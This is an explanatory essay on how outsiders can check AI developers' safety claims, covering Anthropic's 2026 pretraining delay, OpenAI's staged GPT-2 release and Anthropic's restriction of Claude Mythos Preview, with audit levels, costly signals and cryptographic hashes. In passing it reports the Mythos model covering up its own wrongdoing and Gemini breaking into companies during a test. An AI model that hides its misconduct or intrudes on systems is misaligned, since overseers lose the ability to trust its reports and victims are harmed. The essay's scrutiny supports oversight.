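# How outsiders can check an AI developer's safety reasons for acting alone

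## What a safety justification claims and who can check it

Companies that develop advanced AI models sometimes announce that a danger obliges them to keep a model from the public, restrict who can use it, or pause its training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced such a step on 30 November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disclosed a delay in training and called for new rules. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of data.

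Anthropic did this unilaterally, meaning without its rivals' agreement or a government order. A developer's safety justification is the danger it publicly gives as its reason for a unilateral action. Outsiders have trouble judging a safety justification because the company holds most of the evidence and may gain if they believe it. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the essay, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

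### Five claims in one announcement

Amodei's announcement contains five claims, and a reader can believe some of them while doubting the rest.

A safety justification begins with a fact, usually a test result or an incident. Amodei, however, said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic would now require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment is the degree to which a model acts on human intentions and values. Security here mainly means protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. The fact behind the delay is therefore that Anthropic fell short of a standard it had recently set for itself.

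Amodei infers from the shortfall that training the next model behind the old protections would have been too risky. Whether he is right depends on how capable the next model turns out to be, who would try to steal it and what they could do with it, so two security engineers could agree on every weakness in Anthropic's systems and still disagree about whether the risk was too high.

Anthropic's justification also depends on this particular action being needed. Anthropic could instead have trained on schedule while it fixed its security, or trained the model and kept it in-house for longer. Someone who thinks the weights were poorly protected may still think that delaying pretraining was the wrong remedy, or that the delay was too short.

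Whether the developer carried out the action is a separate question. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, from the notes to Amodei's essay, that smaller-scale research continued during the pause and would make up part of the lost time.

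Finally, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Anthropic itself judges whether it is satisfied, so an outsider could not tell in February whether the company had met its condition for ending the delay or dropped that condition.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the sceptical author at Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. The prospectus is decent evidence of performance, but it doesn't show whether the old security was dangerous. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced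 that its AI was responsible. A victim's discovery is strong evidence of an incident, but it doesn't show whether the developer should then stop training, for how long, or whether it did.

### Thresholds, system cards and safety cases

Developers have tried to decide in advance which facts would indicate danger by writing capability thresholds into their own policies. These are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a corresponding level, and a developer that cannot achieve that protection should pause.

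OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold called High and a higher one called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in many well-defended real systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal. Even with a definition this exact, deciding whether a model has reached Critical takes judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" this level in its forthcoming model Astra. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it.

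Publishing a threshold beforehand helps outsiders because the company cannot then set it to suit the occasion, but the rest of the announcement remains vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as a pause, and do not make clear who has the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall at all the companies together. Readers can often tell that a threshold matters but not what the company will do on crossing it.

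A developer usually reports the results of its tests in a system card, a document it writes about the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that developers can give little detail about how they reached their results, and that no common standard governs what evaluation reports include.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument may be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A developer that withholds a model on safety grounds is in effect reporting that it cannot yet complete such an argument. Knowing which step of the argument failed would help outsiders a good deal.

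### Who can check, and with what access

Several groups can test parts of a justification, and they differ in what they see.

| Who | Usual access | Claims they can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Internal records, the models, sometimes the meetings where managers decide | All five | Pay, shares and confidentiality terms tie them to the company |
| Users and victims | The public product; their own logs after an attack | The fact | They see effects and often cannot trace the cause |
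| Rival developers | Published documents; comparable models of their own | The fact and the inference | They compete with the company they are judging |
| Third-party evaluators | Queries to the model, sometimes before release; occasionally records | The fact and the inference; the rest only with records | The developer largely sets the terms |
| Government institutes | Tests before release, by agreement; national-security expertise | The fact and the inference | A developer can often decline |
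| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Potentially all five | The law may not reach the claim in question |

Outside checkers can have four broad kinds of access. The first is to published documents, which anybody can read. The second, called black-box access, lets a checker send queries to a model and read its answers. The third is to internal records, such as training logs, the company's own test results and the minutes of decisions. The fourth lets a checker run the model or conduct experiments independently, for example by retraining it on new material to see what abilities emerge. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box access" only for full access to a model's internals, including the freedom to retrain it, and "grey-box access" for a partial view.

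These differences matter most when a developer claims that its model is too dangerous to release. The version sold to the public has guardrails that can hide what the underlying model can do, so testing that version may neither confirm nor refute the claim. Evaluators can learn more if the developer lets them query a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access makes evaluators less likely to miss dangerous abilities or to overrate abilities.

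Access also includes time, and evaluators are short of it. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days for SecureBio to examine Astra before its release, but NPR reports that SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. If a short test finds a dangerous ability, that can still be good evidence, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no such ability.

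No quantity of queries, however, can show that Anthropic postponed a training run. For that somebody has to see records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, separate evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or a company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. They grade audits on four levels:

- Level 1 typically takes weeks and relies on black-box access, with a limited amount of internal information. It was the peak of practice when they wrote, in January 2026.
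- Level 2 takes months and adds records of how the company allocates its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff across departments.
- Level 3 is oversight over several years, with white-box access and authority to examine any area of concern.
- Level 4 is continuous verification intended to detect active deception.

Level 2 is the lowest level that includes records that could confirm a delay in pretraining. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Anthropic has since announced a partnership for embedded evaluators, who will work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive has said he is interested in a similar arrangement, according to NPR.

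A checker with good access can still look in the wrong place. An auditor may establish that a company's best-known model is under firm control but miss a riskier one that only its staff use. The finding would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it to describe the whole company. Similarly, a checker who confirms that one training run stopped learns little about whether the company has paused until they also know what else its computers were doing.

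### Reasons to overstate a danger, and to understate it

A developer can benefit from exaggerating a model's danger. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very powerful, which attracts publicity and investors. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, who heads OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over its model Claude Mythos, though Altman sells a competing product. The developer may also gain favourable rules. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead. Danger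 is also a more flattering excuse for a late model than a failed training run or a shortage of chips, and an outsider who sees only the delay cannot easily tell which of these caused it.

The reasons to understate a danger are at least as ordinary. A withheld model earns less, and a developer that admits a danger gives evidence to anyone who later sues it. Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. A developer can also say nothing about a danger. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reported that the disclosure followed an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

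A company can face both kinds of pressure at once. It may benefit from stressing how powerful its model is but be hurt by admitting that it controlled a test poorly. Outsiders therefore do better to ask whom each claim benefits than to judge the company's honesty overall. Other things being equal, an admission that embarrasses the developer is more credible than a claim that promotes its product.

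### Cheap and costly signals

A cheap signal is a statement or act that requires little sacrifice from a developer even when the danger behind it is not real. A public warning on its own is a cheap signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a person cannot credibly convey private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff. The classic solution is a costly signal, a step burdensome enough that a bluffer probably won't take it, though a sincere person will.

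According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a signal of this kind works only if faking it leaves the faker worse off, even after counting what the fake brings in. Amodei fairly called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the announcement also pleases investors or helps to win rules that burden competitors, an outsider has to subtract those gains before deciding how much the step hurt the developer.

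CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of cost that the sender of a signal can bear. Sunk costs fall at the outset, and a delay in training becomes one as the weeks pass. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that would be costly to break. Installment costs fall in the future, as when a company submits to continuing verification. Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later, as with investment in more interpretable models. Tying hands depends most on outside checkers, because breaking a promise costs nothing if nobody can detect it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the costs of following through.

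Costly signals are weaker when the prize is very large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that where powerful AI might bring a decisive strategic advantage, restrained countries will be hard to distinguish from aggressive ones by sacrifices that only convey information, because an aggressive country would make them too. The same reasoning applies to a company that expects to dominate a market worth trillions of dollars, which might willingly give up six weeks to gain a reputation for caution.

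### An invented example with numbers

The numbers that follow are invented, and serve only to show how much different kinds of evidence can move an outsider's opinion. Take 1,000 occasions on which a developer might announce an emergency. A real emergency exists in 200 of them, so the prior probability, the one to hold before hearing anything, is 20%. Developers announce an emergency in 90% of the real cases and in 30% of the false ones. That makes 180 true announcements and 240 false ones, and the probability that a given announcement is true is

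180 / (180 + 240) ≈ 43%.

Now suppose developers take a step against their own interests, such as a long delay, in the same 90% of real cases but in only 5% of false ones. Suppose also that an independent test detects 80% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases without one.

| Evidence | Real emergencies | No emergency | Probability of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
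| Cheap announcement | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Costly step alone | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Cheap announcement, then a positive test | 144 | 24 | 86% |
| Cheap announcement, then a negative test | 36 | 216 | 14% |

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is in a real emergency than in a false one. That ratio is 3 to 1 for the announcement, 8 to 1 for the positive test and 18 to 1 for the costly step. The announcement is easy to make, yet it more than doubles the probability that the emergency is real, though the outsider will still think it is more likely false.

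A positive test brings the probability to 86% only if the test's mistakes are independent of the developer's. An evaluator who works from data the developer selected may repeat the developer's exaggeration. If that made the test come back positive for 50% of false announcements instead of 10%, a positive result would bring the probability to only 55%.

The costly step has a different weakness, because it shows that the developer is sincere, and a sincere developer can be wrong. A company that has misread its own tests will accept a delay as willingly as one that has read them correctly, so the 5% has to include honest mistakes as well as bluffs. If the true figure were 20%, the costly step would raise the probability to 53% instead of 82%. A positive result from the independent test, with its original error rates, would then raise it to 90%, while a negative result would return it to 20%,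 where the outsider started.

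## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and said that it would not release the full version. Commentators recalled this decision in 2026 when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more in mostly coherent prose, which was unusual at the time. The seven people who signed the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, who later led *Frontier AI Auditing*.

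### What OpenAI claimed and what it withheld

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, so outsiders could not run the full model.

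OpenAI's evidence for the decision consisted of benchmark scores and samples of text that it acknowledged choosing by hand. No incident had prompted the decision, and OpenAI reported no test of misuse. GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. The online magazine The Gradient objected, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, that the company had argued for the danger from a handful of selected samples. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's inference, because the samples showed only that GPT-2 could write fluently. OpenAI could only forecast whether anyone would use it for disinformation, and whether it would serve them better than paying a person to write lies.

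OpenAI claimed much less about what withholding the model would achieve. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and that withholding the model would only limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to talk. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It had no capability thresholds then, and it did not say what result would settle whether to release the model.

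### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions of a model with time in between to study the effects. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with research partners.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
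| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months; a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.

OpenAI's reasons for the staged release changed during 2019. In May it argued that the 355-million-parameter version carried substantially less risk than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a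 complete staged release. So an outsider can infer little from the timing of the later stages about how dangerous OpenAI still thought GPT-2 was.

### What the partners tested

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes how four universities and research centres studied the unreleased model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked whether readers believed what GPT-2 wrote. In their first results, 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI explained in a footnote that a person had generated many samples and picked some to show, to imitate how a disinformation team might work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

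Cornell then compared the model sizes, with 200 respondents for each. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI had said in August that research of this kind made it more cautious about releasing language models, but in November it said that the new scores made it more inclined to release this one. The two positions are compatible, because the first concerned how convincing the text was at all and the second how much more convincing the full model was. The full model scored 0.19 points above the 774-million version, which had been public since August and scored 0.65 above the 355-million version. But the survey measured how believable single texts were, and OpenAI had originally also worried about volume. A model that writes no better than its predecessor could still do more damage if it needs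 fewer attempts to produce something usable.

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute tested misuse more directly. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a narrower body of text, for each of four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each position. Detection software had low accuracy on these outputs, though the researchers thought it could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. This was the best evidence that OpenAI's fear was technically realistic, but it did not show that extremists wanted such a tool or that its output would persuade more people than the propaganda they already wrote.

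The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases. OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If, for example, 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written, a detector that misclassified 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-written articles but wrongly flag 49,500 written by people.

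OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2's text was convincing, that extremists could adapt the model, and that detection was unreliable. These findings made the original fear more plausible, but OpenAI still released the full model.

The partners had good access by the standards of later outside testing, since they could retrain the model as well as query it. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Because the partners were studying the model's dangers, those grounds could have covered their most important findings. OpenAI had also chosen the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

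### Two graduates rebuild the model

The most independent check came from people OpenAI had not invited. Two days after OpenAI's August report, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 for anyone to download.

*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues replicated GPT-2. They began, as OpenAI had, with web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They removed duplicates, very short documents and Wikipedia, which several benchmarks draw on. They then adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. The training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free. On most datasets, their model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text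 it has not seen, was similar to GPT-2's.

The pair had no previous experience in language modelling, and they argued that an "overwhelming number" of others could do the same. Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that, judging by their figures, their model seemed slightly weaker than the full GPT-2, and that nobody had yet had time to test it properly. The pair had tried to warn OpenAI beforehand by writing to its paper's lead author but never heard back, which a spokesperson put down to the author getting "a lot of email".

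This experiment could test whether withholding the model still limited access to it, which was one part of OpenAI's justification. By August, withholding it limited access only a little, and once the replica was online, hardly at all. Before August, it had some effect. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-size version. A well-funded propaganda agency could probably have built one in the spring, but a spammer who could not program had to wait until someone published a model to download. The work would also have been harder in February than in August, because Gokaslan and Cohen relied on Grover's code, which came out after GPT-2, and on the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models.

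Another replicator, Connor Leahy, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after discussing it with others. He wrote in his *Addendum* that his model was weaker than the original and that releasing it would undermine his message. His decision suggests that persuasion, as well as cost, protected the model for a while, though one person who disagreed could end that protection.

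Gokaslan and Cohen measured what it cost to obtain a model like GPT-2, but no replication could show whether an earlier release would have led to misuse. That is because replication can't measure what determined how spammers or propagandists would have used GPT-2 in February, which included their motives, their alternatives and how readily the public believed them.

Cohen also objected that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI partly conceded this in November, when it said that one purpose of the full release was to improve detection. It also warned that publishing its detector would help adversaries evade detection.

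### A publicity stunt or a trial of a new norm

Many researchers had been hostile from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academics who work on language as largely negative, with some claiming that OpenAI withheld the model only to generate media hype. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win for OpenAI" because, he said, the work was good, withholding it made it look even better while preventing replication, and the company got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. She told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that the policy would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious actors from replicating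 the model.

The way OpenAI announced the model gave the critics grounds for complaint. *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, in The Next Web, reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo. Headlines about a machine too dangerous to release followed. They went further than OpenAI's own post, which ended with a recruitment notice and expressed many doubts about the decision.

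Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that developers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none existed "you have to generate [your own] evidence". OpenAI had already called the decision an experiment in its February announcement and hoped it would serve as a case study, so this defence was not invented in response to criticism. The company's later conduct was largely consistent with running an experiment. It reported at six months, published its sharing agreement for others to use, and finished the staged release after the practical reason for it had weakened.

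As a trial of a norm, staged release could succeed even if GPT-2 was harmless, and there is some evidence that it did. OpenAI said that Hugging Face and the makers of Grover had adopted similar staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs held back the larger versions of its text generator. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had helped to build Grover, praised the gradual process but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) noted that some experts still recommended it. The paper also described a failure in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and the weights leaked 12 days later.

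The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI gave up so little by withholding GPT-2. It was not selling the model, and the main drawback was annoying other researchers. An insincere developer could easily have done the same, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone whether OpenAI was sincere.

### No visible misuse

When OpenAI made the final release in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

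The absence of visible harm in November did not prove that the precaution had been needless, although critics could take it that way. The result would have been the same if GPT-2 was never going to do much harm, or if it was dangerous and the delay kept it from the people who would have abused it.

Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since machine-written text was hard to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody ran a disinformation campaign with GPT-2, and that OpenAI's monitoring had a one in five chance of catching such a campaign. If OpenAI found nothing, the outsider should lower the 50% estimate only to about 44%.

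The best evidence on whether the delay was needed comes from the periods when the restriction was weakest. By November, the replica and the 774-million-parameter version, which readers found almost as credible as the full model, had been public for more than two months. The lack of any known misuse in that time is modest evidence that OpenAI could have released the full model in August without much harm. It is weaker evidence that a full release in February would have done little harm, because the public had barely heard of text like GPT-2's by then and nobody had built a detector for it.

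## Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of what people might do with it. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Outsiders can check such a claim because software maintainers can look for the reported flaws in their code. Over the next seven months, maintainers, partner companies and a British government institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's abilities, but they could say far less about whether Anthropic had needed to keep it from the public.

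### The announcement and its documents

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model and the restriction together. Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon and warned of severe consequences if attackers got hold of such a model. It therefore gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it for defence. Eleven partners joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay, and promised to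 report publicly within 90 days.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's own security researchers, provided the technical evidence. The oldest flaw it described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The researchers also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic was then selling, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned these into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's defences, according to a footnote. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so the post could describe only a few.

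Anthropic also released a system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the card was 244 pages long and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling. The card reported a "striking leap" in hacking ability but no evidence that the model was improving itself. Anthropic included cases where the model covered up its own wrongdoing, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out.

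Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers the risk that the model might act harmfully on its own inside an organisation that relies on it, which is a different danger from the one that led Anthropic to restrict its release. The report leaves out risks from outside users because so few outsiders had the model. Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It removed some passages from the public version, either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets. Its technical staff could read the full text, and it promised to show the missing passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the removals were justified.

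### What a published hash can prove

Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a document. The same document always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody has a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to produce two documents with the same hash.

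Suppose Anthropic writes a report on a flaw in April and publishes only the report's hash. In August, once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, it publishes the report. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one from April. If they match, Anthropic must have had that exact report in April, because it could not have written a new one in August to fit the old hash. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

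Until that happens, a hash proves nothing about what is in the document, which could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. Revealing the report would prove only that Anthropic had it in April. Somebody would still have to confirm that the flaw is real and serious, and the hash cannot show whether the model found it alone or with an expert's help. Fifteen documents are also little evidence for a claim about thousands.

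Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. When Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays visible with a note, so the company cannot remove its mistakes unnoticed. The ledger's dates are less reliable. Anthropic (2026) explains in the dashboard containing the ledger that the "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. To prove when Anthropic had a report, an outsider would need a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

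### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued that Anthropic had left out the facts needed to judge its claim. Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that she asked for the rate of false positives, a comparison of Mythos with existing security tools, and the amount of human review the work had required.

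Each of these could change what "thousands of zero-days" means. If many of the reports are false alarms, the real number is smaller. If older tools would have found the same flaws, the model adds little to what attackers already have. And if experts spent weeks sorting good reports from bad, an attacker without such experts could do much less with the model.

Khlaaf told Mashable that Anthropic's "purposely vague language" raised the question of whether it was trying to attract investment. She said withholding the model also served Anthropic's "safety first" image, because the company could present the decision as a public service while preventing even experts from validating its claims. She thought that talk of catastrophe reflected a misunderstanding of how attacks lead to physical harm, and that Anthropic's own technical post showed a need for expertise that its marketing played down.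 Mashable repeatedly asked Anthropic about these concerns and got no reply.

The technical post had already given a partial answer. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of flaws rested on those 198 reviews. A sample of 198 can be large enough to support an estimate, but only if it resembles the rest of the reports, and Anthropic had sent the findings that seemed most severe for review first. The 89% figure also measures agreement about severity, not the false-positive rate Khlaaf had asked for.

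Her complaint about independent evaluation was overstated, because Anthropic had given the UK's AI Security Institute early access, and the institute published its results within about a week of the launch. Her other requests were reasonable, and Anthropic later met some of them by releasing figures.

### Reviews and patches

On 22 May, in an update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported on the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model had rated 6,202 of the flaws high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% of the flaws they assessed to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. If the rest resemble those reviewed, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

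By November Anthropic's dashboard gave these totals for flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

These totals include findings from other Claude models, so readers cannot tell from them what Mythos Preview contributed. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without outside review. The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

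Anthropic also published a comparison of severity ratings for 1,868 findings, in which Claude and the firms agreed exactly on 88%. This is close to the April figure, but agreement was much lower on the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical. The firms agreed on only 170 of these, or 56%, and rated most of the others high. In April Carlini and colleagues had projected more than a thousand further critical flaws, assuming that the early agreement would hold. The November comparison suggests that this projection was too high. The comparison may also overstate Claude's accuracy, because it covers only findings that reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and some that the firms had downgraded may never have reached it.

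The patches are better evidence than the ratings, because Anthropic hired the review firms, while a maintainer who changes the code has usually examined the problem and has no obvious reason to help Anthropic's publicity. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* counted 97 patched flaws in May, and the number had risen more than sixfold by November. The published records include flaws in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database, and OpenSSL and wolfSSL, which help secure internet connections. Anthropic also reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

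Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws by November. Patching takes time, many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up, so the low patch rate is weak evidence about how many of the flaws were real. It does show that finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, which was part of Anthropic's reason for caution.

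Anthropic gave its weakest answer to Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools. It cited a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. This shows that Mythos Preview can find something the older tools missed. A proper comparison would run both on the same code with the same budget and also count the flaws that the older tools found and the model missed.

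### Partners and rival models

Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, joined Project Glasswing and used Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in more than 50 of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) called the model "a real step forward". Other leading models found a fair number of the same flaws but tended to stop before showing that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious one and prove that the result worked.

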